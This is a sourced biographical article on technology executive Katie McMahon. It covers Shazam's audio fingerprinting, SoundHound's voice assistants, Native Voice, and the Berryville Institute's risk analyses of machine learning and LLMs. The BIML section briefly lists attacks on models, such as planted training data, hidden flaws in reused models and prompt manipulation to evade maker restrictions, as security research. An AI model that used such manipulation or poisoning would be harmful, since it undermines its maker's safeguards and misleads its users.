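# Katie McMahon's career: Shazam, SoundHound and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning

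## Early work in Japan and taking Shazam to market

Katie McMahon is a technology executive who has spent most of her career bringing sound and speech recognition to mobile phones. She ran business development at Shazam, which identifies a song from a few seconds of sound, while the service moved from a dial-in phone number to the iPhone. She then went to SoundHound, a Californian rival that also built a voice assistant, and later joined the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small non-profit in Virginia that studies the security of machine learning.

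Most of the record of this career comes from McMahon herself or from people with a reason to promote her. The fullest account of the early years is Worth's *Katie McMahon*, an undated profile from her time at SoundHound. She gave her own account to a radio trade site in All Access' *Katie McMahon* (2015). Kinsella (2017), the editor of a voice technology news site, published a guest biography in *Introducing The Voicebot Podcast Episode 1 with SoundHound's Katie McMahon*. A speakers' agency makes the largest claims, in a profile page, *Katie McMahon*, and a 2024 post, also titled *Katie McMahon*. News reports establish a few facts. The Los Angeles Times' *Secondhand Serenade tries to break a single through SoundHound* (2010) quoted her that December as a vice president of SoundHound, and Mobile World Live later interviewed her as its vice president of sales and marketing.

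| Role | Dates | How good the dates are |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Communication Inc., Tokyo: special projects for the management | Before Westport | Approximate; the profiles give no years |
| Westport Communications, Tokyo: founder and chief executive | About 2002 to 2004 | Approximate; 2002 rests on her profiles |
| Shazam: vice president of business development | 2004 to 2009 or 2010 | Disputed |
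| SoundHound: vice president, later also general manager | There by December 2010; general manager by July 2015 | Firm for these two points, approximate for the start and end |
| Native Voice: president and chief operating officer | After SoundHound | Approximate; the agency gives no years |
| BIML: member and co-author | By January 2024 | Firm; a publication date fixes it |

### Virginia and Tokyo

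McMahon studied political and social thought at the University of Virginia, where she earned her bachelor's degree with high distinction. She also played on a Virginia women's lacrosse team that won the national championship, according to Worth.

McMahon told All Access that she went to Japan because she expected mobile to be the next major wave after the internet and wanted to work where the technology was most advanced. Her first employer there was Japan Communication Inc., where, by Kinsella's account, she worked with the executives on investor relations and on preparing for a stock market listing. She then founded Westport Communications, a mobile virtual network operator that sold mobile data service and hardware. Such an operator has no network of its own, so it buys capacity wholesale from a mobile carrier and resells it under its own name and at its own prices. It depends on its contract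 with the carrier, as Shazam did in America before the app stores. None of the profiles covers Westport's customers, its revenue or how the company ended.

The claim that McMahon was the first Western woman to launch a technology company in Japan, with Westport, is unconfirmed. Worth states that in 2002 she "was recognized as" the first, but does not name who recognised her. The agency's post uses stronger wording, that she "made history" as the first. Kinsella's biography covers Westport but does not mention the distinction. The claim is best attributed to her profile, since no report from 2002 has been found to support it and such a broad "first" would be hard to establish. Doing so would require deciding what counts as a technology company and checking every earlier founder.

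### How Shazam recognises a song

Avery Wang, an audio engineer with a Stanford doctorate, invented the technology McMahon went on to sell, and she had no part in designing it. Chris Barton, who founded Shazam with Wang and two others, told Warner in *This is the story behind Shazam* that specialists had called the task impossible: existing systems could match clean audio against small databases, but not a noisy phone recording against a very large one.

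Wang described his solution in a 2003 paper, *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*. The software starts with a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a recording has at each frequency at each moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than those around them, and discards their loudness. Wang compared the resulting scatter of dots to a star map. The strongest peaks tend to survive background noise and a poor microphone, so the dots from a recording made in a bar largely match those from the original track.

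A single dot does little to identify a track. If the chart has 1,024 frequency bands, a dot's frequency carries only 10 bits of information, and millions of other dots share it. Wang therefore paired each dot with several that come shortly after it. Each pair yields a hash, a number that combines the earlier dot's frequency, the later dot's frequency and the time between them. The database stores every hash with its track and the time in the track at which the pair begins. Because the hash doesn't include that starting time, the same pair produces the same hash wherever in the song the listener starts recording. A track's full set of hashes is its audio fingerprint.

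To identify a sample, the software computes its hashes, looks each one up and subtracts the time in the sample from the time in the database track. Take an invented case in which a listener begins recording exactly 60 seconds into Song A:

| Hash (two frequency bands, time gap) | Time in sample | Match found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 455, 1.2 s | 2.0 s | Song A at 62.0 s | 60.0 s |
| 512, 410, 0.8 s | 5.5 s | Song A at 65.5 s | 60.0 s |
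| 220, 640, 1.5 s | 9.1 s | Song A at 69.1 s | 60.0 s |
| 130, 388, 0.6 s | 4.0 s | Song A at 131.7 s | 127.7 s |
| 300, 455, 1.2 s | 2.0 s | Song B at 14.4 s | 12.4 s |
| 220, 640, 1.5 s | 9.1 s | Song B at 97.1 s | 88.0 s |

Three of Song A's matches have the same offset, 60.0 seconds, so Song A scores 3. Song B shares two hashes with the sample, but their offsets differ, so it scores 1. True matches share an offset instead of scattering as chance matches do. A real identification needs more than three matches at the same offset, and the operator sets the threshold based on the rate of false identifications it will accept, such as one in a thousand.

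Pairing dots makes the search faster but takes more storage. Each pair is described by three values of 10 bits each, or 30 bits in total, which makes it about a million times more specific than a lone dot. If each dot pairs with ten others, the sample and the database each contain ten times as many hashes, so the search is about 1,000,000 ÷ (10 × 10), or 10,000, times faster and needs ten times the storage. Both dots in a pair also have to survive the noise. If each dot has a 30% chance of surviving, a given pair has only a 9% chance. But the chance that a dot survives along with at least one of its ten partners is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 29%, almost the same as for a single dot.

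Wang tested the method on 250 excerpts against 10,000 popular tracks, mixing in noise he had recorded in a pub. With 15 seconds of sound, it identified half the songs even when the noise had about eight times the power of the music. When the sound was compressed as in a mobile phone call, it identified half only if the noise had no more than about twice the music's power. This loss mattered commercially because every query in 2003 was a voice call. The method recognises only recordings already in the database, and Wang did not expect it to work on live performances.

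### Selling it to carriers, handset makers and iPhone owners

McMahon's job was to get this system in front of people who owned phones. In Britain, where the service opened in 2002, a user dialled 2580, the four digits down the middle of the keypad, held the phone towards the music and got the title and artist back by text. Barton told Warner that each identification cost 50 pence, which Shazam collected through a premium-rate text message. Advertising to one new customer cost a lot compared with what that customer went on to spend, and the company had to raise money on bad terms in 2002 and 2003. Barton left for a job at Google in 2004, the year McMahon joined, according to her profiles.

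Premium texts did not exist in the United States, so Shazam needed carriers to offer the service and charge for it. The first was AT&T Wireless, in April 2004. Its customers dialled #ID and held the phone to the music for about 15 seconds, as RCR Wireless News' *AWS spins out music recognition service* (2004) reported. The first try was free, and each later one cost $1 plus airtime. Shazam provided the service with a company called Musicphone. Two months later, in RCR Wireless News' *Music, wireless intersect to tune in on revenues* (2004), the analyst Linda Barrabee doubted that music recognition would become more than a minor product, since it needed costly marketing and would be hard to turn from a pay-per-use service into a monthly subscription. The same article reported that MusiKube, a competitor, had postponed its American launch because record labels, carriers and text-messaging companies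 were still arguing over prices and revenue shares.

Handset makers offered Shazam another way to reach customers. In April 2005 it agreed with Motorola to build song recognition into Motorola's phones, so that the phone would capture the music and show the answer on its screen, according to RCR Wireless News' *Motorola to embed Shazam music-ID software in phones* (2005). Carriers meanwhile began installing the software on phones before selling them. Barrabee had been too pessimistic about subscriptions. Barton recalled that AT&T customers could try the program and then pay by the month, and that the income helped carry the company through its lean years.

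Few Americans using Shazam's technology knew it was Shazam's, because the company sold it as a "white label" service that carriers offered under their own names. This arrangement brought in steady money but did little for the brand. Leonard (2008), in *Shazam comes out of the shadows*, described AT&T's version, Music ID, which cost $3.99 a month, and Verizon's, Song ID, which came with a $15 monthly entertainment package. Verizon launched Song ID in May 2007 and eventually counted more than 100 million requests.

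The iPhone reversed that. On 10 July 2008, as Apple opened its App Store, Shazam announced a free app under its own name (Shazam, 2008). By then the company had more than 15 million users and worked with 75 carriers in over 60 countries. Shazam (2008) reported 1.5 million iPhone downloads by late September, and the following March the Los Angeles Times' *Shazam looks for ways to get more people to share music* put the number at 5 million. Unlike the carriers, iPhone owners did not pay Shazam. Leonard wrote that the company planned to make money from the app through advertising, and its chief executive, Andrew Fisher, was soon also talking about subscriptions and concert tickets.

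Worth credits McMahon with creating and leading Shazam's mobile strategy, including the iPhone launch and "distribution and marketing deals" with handset makers and global carriers. She told All Access that she built up the mobile business and brand and launched it on the iPhone "to huge success". Both accounts link her to carrier and handset contracts in general, but neither names one. The reports on the AT&T Wireless and Motorola deals do not mention her. Shazam's spokesman on the Motorola deal was Claus Nehmzow, its international development director, and the iPhone announcement quotes only Fisher. Her absence is weak evidence that she wasn't involved, since companies usually put a chief executive or a regional head in front of the press. The AT&T Wireless and Motorola deals show the market she worked in, but no one has shown that they were hers. In *How We Met Shazam*, Nenad Marovac,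 an investor who sat on Shazam's board, names Rahul Powar as the engineer who built the iPhone app.

### The dates at Shazam and the credit for its growth

Marovac is also the only witness to her hiring who was neither promoting McMahon nor employing her to promote a later product. He wrote that he and his colleagues helped with Shazam's American launch by introducing "Kathie McMahon", "the company's first key US hire". McMahon's version is that she moved from Japan to London to join "a very small start-up". Both accounts could be true if she began at the London head office and took charge of the American market, but this appears in no source. Marovac's memory is imperfect, since he misspells her name and dates the iPhone app to 2009, a year late. He was also writing about his own usefulness to the company. His account is still good evidence that she joined early and worked on the American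 side.

Sources differ on how long she stayed at Shazam. Worth gives 2004 to 2009, the agency's post gives 2004 to 2010, and McMahon herself says "nearly six years". If she started in early 2004, nearly six years would end around the turn of 2009 to 2010, which a profile writer could round to either year. A later start in 2004 would favour 2010. The Los Angeles Times has her speaking for SoundHound, which had attracted her with its plans for talking to machines, by December 2010. A departure in late 2009 or during 2010 is consistent with all these accounts.

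The agency's account of what she achieved there does not fit. Both its post and its profile page credit her time at Shazam with growth to 2 billion installs and 70 billion queries, leading to the sale to Apple. The dates rule this out:

- In about early 2009, near the end of her stay, Fisher gave the total as 35 million users, in Pollstar's *Shazam!*
- By the summer of 2011, after she had left, Shazam had recognised just over 1 billion songs since its launch, by Apple's count. That is less than a fiftieth of the agency's figure.
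- Downloads reached 1 billion only in 2016, as Knowledge at Wharton reported, under Rich Riley, who had become chief executive in 2013.
- Apple (2018) completed the purchase on 24 September 2018, at least seven years after her departure.
- Recognitions passed 70 billion in 2022, according to Creative Industries News (2024), so they cannot have led to a sale four years earlier.

The figure of 2 billion installs matches Apple's current App Store listing for *Shazam*. When Marovac wrote about the sale, he said the app was on "over a billion phones". The agency seems to have credited a former vice president with the product's latest totals.

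Much of the later growth also came through channels that did not exist during McMahon's years working with carriers. Barton said growth took off with the iPhone and the App Store, and that Apple's television advertisements for the app helped enormously. Riley pointed to Shazam's integration into Siri, Apple's voice assistant, at a time when business from the telecom partners was flat or shrinking. McMahon can fairly claim some credit for the start of this growth, because the app launched while she led the mobile strategy and the carrier deals had kept the company in business long enough to launch it. She claimed about as much in her account to All Access, which did not mention billions of installs and came three years before the sale to Apple.

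## Voice assistants at SoundHound and Native Voice

SoundHound was Shazam's closest rival when McMahon moved there. Keyvan Mohajer, its chief executive, had started the company with other Stanford graduates in 2005, and its app could name both songs playing on a radio and tunes that a user sang or hummed. McMahon told All Access that she joined because of the founders' technical ability and their plan to change how people use connected devices. She expected people to eventually speak to computers, phones, cars and refrigerators. She said this in July 2015, a month after SoundHound launched a voice assistant, so hindsight may have shaped her account. But she was already promoting a voice search app in May 2011, which suggests that speech was part of her job from early on.

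### Her post, her dates and the Nasdaq listing

The only exact date for McMahon's start at SoundHound, 4 June 2010, comes from *Kathleen McMahon*, a profile on the French-language financial data site Zonebourse. The profile is a poor source, since Zonebourse confuses Shazam with a payments company in Iowa and still lists her at SoundHound, but the date fits the other evidence of when she left Shazam.

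McMahon was vice president of sales and marketing by about 2013, and vice president and general manager by June 2015. Kinsella described her in 2017 as responsible for the consumer business, with a leading role in strategy, sales, partnerships and marketing. Mohajer usually explained the technology in public, while McMahon presented the products and their uses. Worth credits her with having "driven the launches" of the Hound assistant and the Houndify platform. Press interviews show that she promoted both, but not how she and Mohajer divided the decisions behind them. The agency's post also calls her the lead inventor on several patents in speech recognition and language understanding, but doesn't identify the patents or their owners.

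She was still general manager in October 2019, when she spoke to The Irish Times' *The Voice Squad* before a conference in Dublin. She had apparently left by 6 August 2021, when Neosensory, a maker of wearable devices, announced her as an adviser. Its announcement, *Tech Executive and Global Innovation Leader Katie McMahon joins as Strategic Advisor* (2021), describes SoundHound as a past job.

The agency claims in its post that her work at SoundHound "culminated in" the company's listing on Nasdaq, which came more than eight months after the Neosensory announcement. SoundHound went public by merging with Archimedes Tech SPAC Partners, a shell company created to take a private business onto the stock market. The merger closed on 26 April 2022 and trading began two days later, according to SoundHound (2022). McMahon helped build the business, but nothing links her to the listing itself.

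### Searching by humming

Shazam's audio fingerprint doesn't work on humming. A person humming reproduces none of the instruments and usually chooses a different key and speed, so few of the fingerprint's peaks match. Humming does preserve the melody, the pattern of steps up and down in pitch.

The first six notes of "Happy Birthday", for example, move by 0, +2, −2, +5 and −1 semitones, where a semitone is the smallest step on a piano. Someone who starts lower hums every note at a lower pitch, but the steps between notes stay the same. A program can search for those steps while allowing for wrong notes and uneven timing.

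SoundHound called its technology Sound2Sound. According to the company description in The Robot Report, it compares sound directly with sound instead of converting it to text. McMahon argued that it was useful for people who had a tune in their head but no words to type into Google. She also told Mobile World Live that an app needs a "wow" moment within its first ten seconds, and that recognising a hummed song provided one.

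The SoundHound app had 2 million users in early 2010, when it dropped its old name, Midomi, and had been downloaded 140 million times by about 2013. The Los Angeles Times reported that in December 2010 the free version allowed five music searches a month and the unlimited version cost $5. In October 2011 the company counted about 4 million song requests a day, according to the newspaper's *SoundHound music app* (2011).

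### Making radio "clickable"

SoundHound for Radio was McMahon's attempt to earn advertising money from this audience. It began in about 2013 with the radio network Dial Global, later renamed Westwood One. Early users included the insurer GEICO and the record company Big Machine, according to RBR's *Dial Global launches "SoundHound for Radio"*. In June 2015 the partners opened it to local stations.

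McMahon told All Access that SoundHound had added "asynchronous content recognition technology" that could match the sound to a specific local station at any point in its broadcast. Ordinary song recognition cannot do this, because many stations play the same recording, and talk and advertisements are not in the song database. McMahon did not explain the method, but such a system would need the stations' own broadcasts to compare with the sound from the phone.

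Listeners pressed the same orange button they used to identify songs. According to Westwood One and SoundHound (2015), this opened a page with the station's branding, which could include a contest, a coupon or other content along with the song's details. McMahon gave concert tickets and free pizza as examples. The station could then see how many people had clicked, which internet radio could already tell advertisers but broadcast radio could not.

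She offered stations access to "265 million total users globally". That number almost certainly includes everyone who had ever installed the app, since SoundHound had announced 260 million unique downloads a month earlier. The 100 million downloads in the United States were more relevant to an American station, but neither figure shows how many people still used the app.

McMahon predicted that every station would need the product. Westwood One itself later signed with a competitor, NextRadio, whose app also showed advertisements in time with the broadcast and tracked listeners' responses, as RAMP's *Westwood One, TagStation Hook Up* reported. SoundHound for Radio had not become the industry standard she expected, though the deal doesn't prove that it had failed.

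### From speech to meaning

SoundHound used the name Hound twice, first for an app in May 2011 that searched only for music. A user spoke the name of an artist or song and got lyrics, videos and a preview. McMahon told The Next Web that SoundHound matched a "fingerprint" of the voice against a database, while some companies turned speech into text first (*SoundHound's new voice app "Hound" wants to change the way we search*, 2011). The reviewer got accurate results for five of ten searches. The app found Michael Jackson but not the much more obscure Megapuss.

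The second Hound, which SoundHound launched as a test version in June 2015, was a general voice assistant. McMahon's example for All Access was a search for New York hotels with a gym, a pool and free Wi-Fi for less than $300 a night. To answer it, an assistant has to turn one sentence into several instructions for a hotel database:

| Part of the request | What the software must work out |
|---|---|
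| Hotels | The subject, and so which database to search |
| New York | The location |
| Gym, pool, free Wi-Fi | Three conditions that every result must meet |
| Less than $300 a night | An upper limit on the nightly price |

Most assistants processed spoken requests in two stages. Speech recognition software turned the sound into text, and natural language understanding software then interpreted it. If the recogniser wrote "Jim" for "gym", the second program might ignore the request for a gym or search for a hotel named Jim. McMahon argued in PYMNTS's *SoundHound GM* that this two-step process carries errors from the first step into the second, loses context, and takes longer to produce an answer.

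Speech-to-meaning combined the two stages. Mohajer told International Business Times that most people would call combining them a bad idea, but that it was a good one and "just really hard to do". In principle, the software can identify hotels as the subject and New York as the place while the user is still talking, which leaves less to do when the sentence ends. It can also use the meaning so far to help recognise words, since "gym" is more likely than "Jim" in a request about hotel facilities. The approach differed less from other systems than McMahon suggested, because speech recognisers already favour words that commonly occur together.

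SoundHound's launch announcement, which Android Police's *SoundHound Has Developed Its Own Voice Assistant To Take On Google Now* (2015) reprinted, claimed the fastest and most accurate results of any mobile voice service. It included no measurements. Reviewers supported the claim about speed and found Hound unusually good at requests with several conditions, but it was not the most accurate assistant overall:

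- 9to5Google's *Here's how Hound beta compares to Google Now (Video)* asked for hotels in Austin with at least two stars and Wi-Fi that accepted pets and cost under $200. Hound listed several, while Google Now returned ordinary search results. Google Now directly answered when Barack Obama was born, and Hound did not. The reviewer found no clear winner.
- Popular Science's *We Tested SoundHound's New Smartphone Assistant 'Hound' And Were Surprised* found that Hound could rank nearby lunch places by price and distance. Asked to schedule a 5:30 meeting with Rebecca, it created one at 5:31 called "baca".
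- CIO's *Android virtual assistant showdown* put 100 questions to Hound, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. Google Now did best overall, but only Hound understood a request for San Francisco hotels under $400 that weekend.
- Tom's Guide's *Hound Virtual Assistant Is Smart, But Siri Is Better* found Hound faster than Siri and better at excluding types of restaurant. It could not set a timer or an alarm, and the reviewer decided to delete it.

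When Hound left its test phase in March 2016, a CIO reviewer asked it to narrow a search for Manhattan restaurants to "more affordable" ones, and it directed her to a town called Moore (*Meet Hound, a hands-free virtual assistant that's smarter and faster than Siri*, 2016). This mistake is relevant to McMahon's argument because a system that used the meaning of the request to choose between similar sounds should have avoided it.

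The effect of the combined design can't be isolated from the reviews, since they compared finished products. Faster servers or shorter answers could also have made Hound quicker. In a 2016 interview for CIO's *SoundHound music-discovery app gains voice control*, McMahon called Hound "a step ahead" of its main rivals because users could build on earlier questions. CIO's own tests had found Hound much faster than Siri but apparently less accurate than Google Now.

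### Houndify and the argument against the big platforms

Hound was partly an advertisement for Houndify, the platform that SoundHound wanted other companies to use. "You can't launch a platform without a product," Mohajer told International Business Times. A company's app or device sent speech or text to Houndify, which interpreted the request using "domains", each covering a subject such as weather or hotels. Opus Research's *Unleash the Hound* (2015) cites McMahon as saying that Hound began with about fifty domains. She rejected the idea that SoundHound was a music company that had changed course, and later told The Irish Times that the founders had begun with voice in 2005 but were well ahead of their time.

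Houndify was a white-label service, like the one Shazam had sold to carriers, and McMahon now presented its lack of branding as its main attraction. In 2015 she said SoundHound would supply the technology for voice interfaces in cars and coffee machines rather than install them itself. She told PYMNTS that Amazon and Google invited other companies to connect to their assistants, which drew those companies' customers into a relationship with Amazon or Google. Both also had shopping, search and advertising businesses to support. A driver using Hyundai's system, she said, should feel that they were talking to Hyundai. In 2019 she told The Irish Times that brands could use SoundHound's tools without feeling "tied to one of the major internet companies' platforms".

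Her public case was mostly about brands and customer relationships, but her colleague Kamyar Mohajer explicitly listed "data ownership" among Houndify's benefits in Speech Technology's *ReadSpeaker Partners with SoundHound*.

McMahon also told PYMNTS that a company has to build its voice technology in-house, because otherwise it licenses "a black box from somebody else" and cannot fully own the result. She meant this as praise for SoundHound, but the same objection applied to SoundHound's customers. A carmaker using Houndify kept its name on the assistant but still relied on an outside firm to interpret what drivers said. Houndify offered companies a supplier that was less likely to compete with them, which was valuable but did not make them independent.

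Large companies invested in SoundHound and used its technology. It raised $100 million in 2018 from backers including Hyundai, Daimler, Orange and Tencent. In 2019 the Irish Times listed Mercedes-Benz, Peugeot, Hyundai, Kia and Opel among the brands using its technology. Deutsche Telekom announced its partnership with SoundHound that October (*Deutsche Telekom and SoundHound Make Their Partnership Public with Houndify Supporting Magenta*, 2019). By 2022 SoundHound also supplied technology for Honda's cars in Europe and had agreed to develop in-car systems with LG (Speech Technology, *2022 Speech Industry Award Winner*, 2022).

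Other independent suppliers had a harder time. Microsoft completed its $19.7 billion purchase of Nuance, one of the oldest speech companies, in March 2022. Cerence, whose software was in more than half the world's cars, had lost a third of its market value the month before. Picovoice, a smaller competitor, reported both facts in its *Voice AI Annual Review*. Nuance's sale shows a risk that McMahon's argument left out. A customer may choose an independent supplier to avoid the big platforms, only for one of them to buy that supplier.

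SoundHound stayed independent and grew. Its revenue was $21 million in 2021, around the time McMahon left, and it expected $160 million to $178 million for 2025, according to Oracle's *SoundHound brings voice and conversational AI solutions to products and services worldwide*. Oracle sells computing capacity to SoundHound, so it has an interest in presenting the company as a success, and these figures are for revenue, not profit. Much of the newer business is also very different from the consumer apps McMahon ran. SoundHound had expanded into restaurants, healthcare and financial services, and it has a deal to provide an agent that takes telephone orders for the Red Lobster chain.

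The white-label idea has lasted, though, and McMahon was right that businesses would pay for voice systems under their own names. One healthcare provider named its SoundHound assistant Denise after a popular call centre employee, according to a SoundHound notice. McMahon also told PYMNTS that in 200 years people would not be calling their machines "Google" or "Alexa".

### Native Voice

Siri came with the phone, but users had to install Hound and open it, a disadvantage that better language understanding could not fix. McMahon's next company, Native Voice, worked on this problem. John Goscha founded it in 2020 so that a company's assistant could respond directly to its own wake word, the phrase that makes a device start listening. Goscha explained in *John Goscha CEO of Native Voice on Simultaneous Access* (2022) that the user would not have to open an app or go through another assistant.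 Native Voice raised $14 million in 2021, according to *iHeartMedia Taps Native Voice to Build a Voice Assistant for iHeartRadio* (2022).

Native Voice's main partner was the headphone maker Skullcandy. Some Skullcandy models were to respond both to "Hey Skullcandy", for controlling music and calls, and to Alexa. In December 2022 Native Voice announced "Hey iHeart", which would let a wearer ask for a radio station or a stream based on an artist without downloading iHeart's app. In the announcement McMahon, as president and chief operating officer, stressed that users would not have to take out their phones, much as she had promoted Hound as a replacement for typing and tapping.

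Houndify gave companies an alternative to Amazon's assistant, whereas Native Voice put companies' own assistants next to Amazon's on the same device. This gave a brand its own way to reach customers, but only on devices whose makers agreed to include Native Voice's software.

More products followed in 2023. Native Voice put its software inside Skullcandy's app in May, and TuneIn, an internet radio service, launched "Hey TuneIn" in September. S&P Global AutoTechInsight reported that Native Voice also worked with Walmart on a transmitter that brought the assistants to cars without Bluetooth. What happened to Native Voice after that is unclear, with no known announcement of a closure or a sale of the company. There are no published sales or usage figures for the assistants.

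It is also unclear how long McMahon held the post. She held it in December 2022, and Neosensory's August 2021 account of her career did not mention Native Voice, so she probably started between those dates. The agency's 2024 post and the text of its profile page list Native Voice among her advisory roles, although the page's heading still gives her title as president and chief operating officer. Most likely, she had given up the executive post by 2024 and stayed on as an adviser.

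## Joining the Berryville Institute and its study of language model risks

By January 2024 McMahon had left the presidency of Native Voice and joined BIML. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, leads the institute. In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw (2023) dates the institute's founding to January 2019.

In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), which the computing association USENIX published, McGraw told Rik Farrow that he had studied AI and cognitive science for seven years in the 1980s. He then made his career in software security, mostly at Cigital, a company that Synopsys bought in 2016. After retiring, he began reading new papers to see what had changed in machine learning over 30 years, and decided that the people building neural networks knew nothing about security.

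BIML still works partly as a reading group. Members meet on Fridays to discuss scientific papers, which they add to an annotated bibliography with hundreds of entries. They occasionally publish longer works that anyone may copy and share. BIML's listed publications include a classification of known attacks from May 2019, an introductory article in the magazine *IEEE Computer* that August, and risk analyses from January 2020 and January 2024.

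Two other members, Harold Figueroa and Richie Bonett, worked on both risk analyses. Figueroa used to direct a machine intelligence laboratory at a contractor for the American intelligence agencies and now works full time at BIML. Bonett grew up in Berryville and is an engineer at Verisign, which runs part of the internet's address system.

### When McMahon joined

The earliest dated evidence of McMahon at BIML is *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, the institute's press release of 24 January 2024 for the second analysis. It lists her as a founder, along with McGraw, Figueroa and Bonett. It also describes her as the former president of Native Voice, so she had left that job by then.

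The claim that McMahon was a founder is doubtful. McGraw, Figueroa, Victor Shepardson and Bonett wrote the institute's first report, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020). A founder need not have worked on that report, but the release leaves out Shepardson, and the four "founders" it lists are exactly the four people who wrote the 2024 report. Whoever wrote the release probably listed the current team. McGraw said in March 2024 that McMahon "has become a local here in Berryville", which also suggests that she arrived later, and in October 2019 she was still general manager at SoundHound.

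McMahon most likely joined the institute between early 2020 and January 2024. No account gives her reason for joining. McGraw introduced her to Farrow as someone who had worked on sound recognition and music understanding for twenty years. Her jobs in that field were mainly on the business side, and none of her profiles mentions earlier work in security.

### From 78 risks to 81

Both reports are architectural risk analyses, in which analysts divide a system's design into parts and ask what could go wrong in each, whether or not anyone has attacked it yet. McGraw and his co-authors chose this method in 2020 because they thought machine learning was repeating a mistake from the early days of software security, when companies waited for someone to break a program, fixed that one hole and waited for the next.

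The 2020 report divides a generic machine learning system into nine parts and adds risks that arise between or across them. McGraw's slides give the number of risks for each:

| Part of the system | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | 13 | Confidential information ends up inside the trained model |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | An attacker introduces bias through the labels on the data |
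| Datasets | 7 | An attacker plants false examples |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | A system that keeps learning in use drifts from its purpose |
| Evaluation | 7 | The test data are too similar to the training data |
| Inputs | 5 | A tiny change to a picture makes the system misidentify it |
| Model | 5 | A reused model contains a hidden flaw |
| Inference algorithm | 5 | Nobody knows why the system gives the answers it does |
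| Outputs | 7 | An attacker alters results before they reach the user |
| System as a whole | 10 | People trust the results too much |

Of the 78 risks, 28 concern data before training starts. Many don't require an attacker. For example, a careless engineer can choose bad test data.

To use the list, an engineer matches the nine parts to a real product, then goes through the risks for each part and decides which ones apply. The 2020 report does this matching for Google's translation system. The system's raw data included Wikipedia articles and news sites, and dataset assembly meant sorting the text into pairs of sentences in two languages.

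The 2024 report applies the method to LLMs and identifies 81 risks. It keeps the nine parts but groups them by who controls them. Someone using an LLM can see five of them: the raw data in the world, the inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and the outputs. The company that built the foundation model controls the other four, which are dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation.

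The priorities changed more than the total did. In 2020 the top risk was adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the system. Recursive pollution tops the 2024 list, which also includes data debt (accumulated errors and rubbish in datasets too big to check) and prompt manipulation (a user wording a request to get around the maker's restrictions).

No source records which of the four authors did what, so none of the 81 risks can safely be credited to McMahon. McGraw did most of the talking to the press, speaking for himself. He told Farrow, for example, that testing a model by attacking it could not show that it was safe, and described the practice with an obscenity that he asked Farrow to print.

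He also said that LLMs do not reason or understand and only predict likely words. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his claim is no longer a useful guide to what they can do.

### The 23 black box risks

A black box risk comes from decisions that the maker of a foundation model makes before anyone else uses it. McGraw described three stages of the maker's work to Farrow. The maker first trains the model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the internet. In a second round of training, people show the model what good answers look like. Finally, the maker writes standing instructions that steer the model's conversations.

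A bank that builds a customer assistant on another company's model can limit what customers type, check the answers and decide which accounts the assistant may open. But it can't find out whether the training text included stolen records or planted falsehoods, what the maker removed, or which tests the model failed before release. Of the risks in the report, 23 (28%) are of this kind. "They just say, 'Here's the box'," McGraw said of model makers in Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*.

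The bank could avoid the problem by building its own model, but few organisations can. McGraw put the cost at more than $100 million in 2024. The necessary text was also becoming harder to get, as companies that had once gathered it freely began to restrict access to what they owned. McGraw calls this "data feudalism". When Farrow suggested training a model on Virginia's laws and court cases alone, McGraw replied that together they would make only a "data puddle".

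Choosing carefully among existing models doesn't solve the problem either. Users have no useful measures for comparing foundation models and little data on which model suits which job, according to the report's summary, reprinted in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024).

McMahon had also warned against black boxes while at SoundHound, but she was concerned about ownership, whereas the BIML report discusses them as a security problem. The term is common in engineering, so its use in both places isn't evidence that she wrote this part of the report.

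### The call for disclosure

McMahon and her co-authors want governments to make companies disclose what goes into foundation models and how they build them. McGraw compared this to the list of ingredients on a can of food. A buyer who saw that a model contained text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse, could ask why or choose another model. The report includes a suggestion to regulators for each of the 23 risks.

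The institute's study also argues for regulating the makers of LLMs before their users. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) quotes its view that the makers "should be held accountable for the risks they have brought into the world". The institute calls it "folly" to control how people use LLMs while leaving the models' design alone, because a user can't manage a risk that only the maker can see.

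Disclosing a model's sources could reveal that its maker had used unreliable or legally doubtful text, but it would not explain why the model gives a particular answer, as McGraw conceded when Farrow asked him about labelling the data. Letting people download the finished model does not solve the problem either. A downloaded model does not come with a readable record of its training text, and McGraw told TechTarget that the risks exist in both open and closed models.

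A security manager might also have more urgent concerns. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading that criminals had easier ways to get what they wanted, such as impersonating someone to trick a company's engineers. This is a good reason not to spend a whole security budget on exotic attacks against models, but it is a weaker objection to BIML's list, because a model trained on wrong information can mislead its users even if no criminal is involved.

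European law has moved some way towards BIML's position. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A summary is much less than the full account BIML wanted, but the maker has the duty to provide it.

### Recursive pollution

Recursive pollution begins when an LLM gives a wrong answer in confident language and someone posts it on the internet. The maker of a later model collects that page along with billions of others, and the new model learns the mistake as if a person had written it. Its users then post more pages containing the mistake, so it seems better supported in the next model's training data. McGraw compares the process to the feedback from a guitar held too close to its amplifier, which gets louder with each pass through the loop.

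An invented example shows how fast this can happen. People have written 1,000 pages on some topic, and 20 of them are wrong. Each new model repeats the errors in its training data at the same rate and makes fresh errors in a further 3% of the pages it writes. Its users post 1,000 of those pages before the next model's maker collects data. The result depends heavily on whether makers keep the human pages:

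| Model | Wrong pages in training data if makers keep all earlier pages | Wrong pages in training data if makers use only the previous model's pages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 3.5% | 5% |
| Third | 4.5% | 8% |
| Fourth | 5.25% | 11% |

For instance, the second model's 3.5% comes from 70 wrong pages out of 2,000, 20 by humans and 50 by the first model. Errors increase in both columns, but much more slowly when the human pages remain. In this example, no one corrects mistakes or filters out bad pages. Doing either would slow the increase further.

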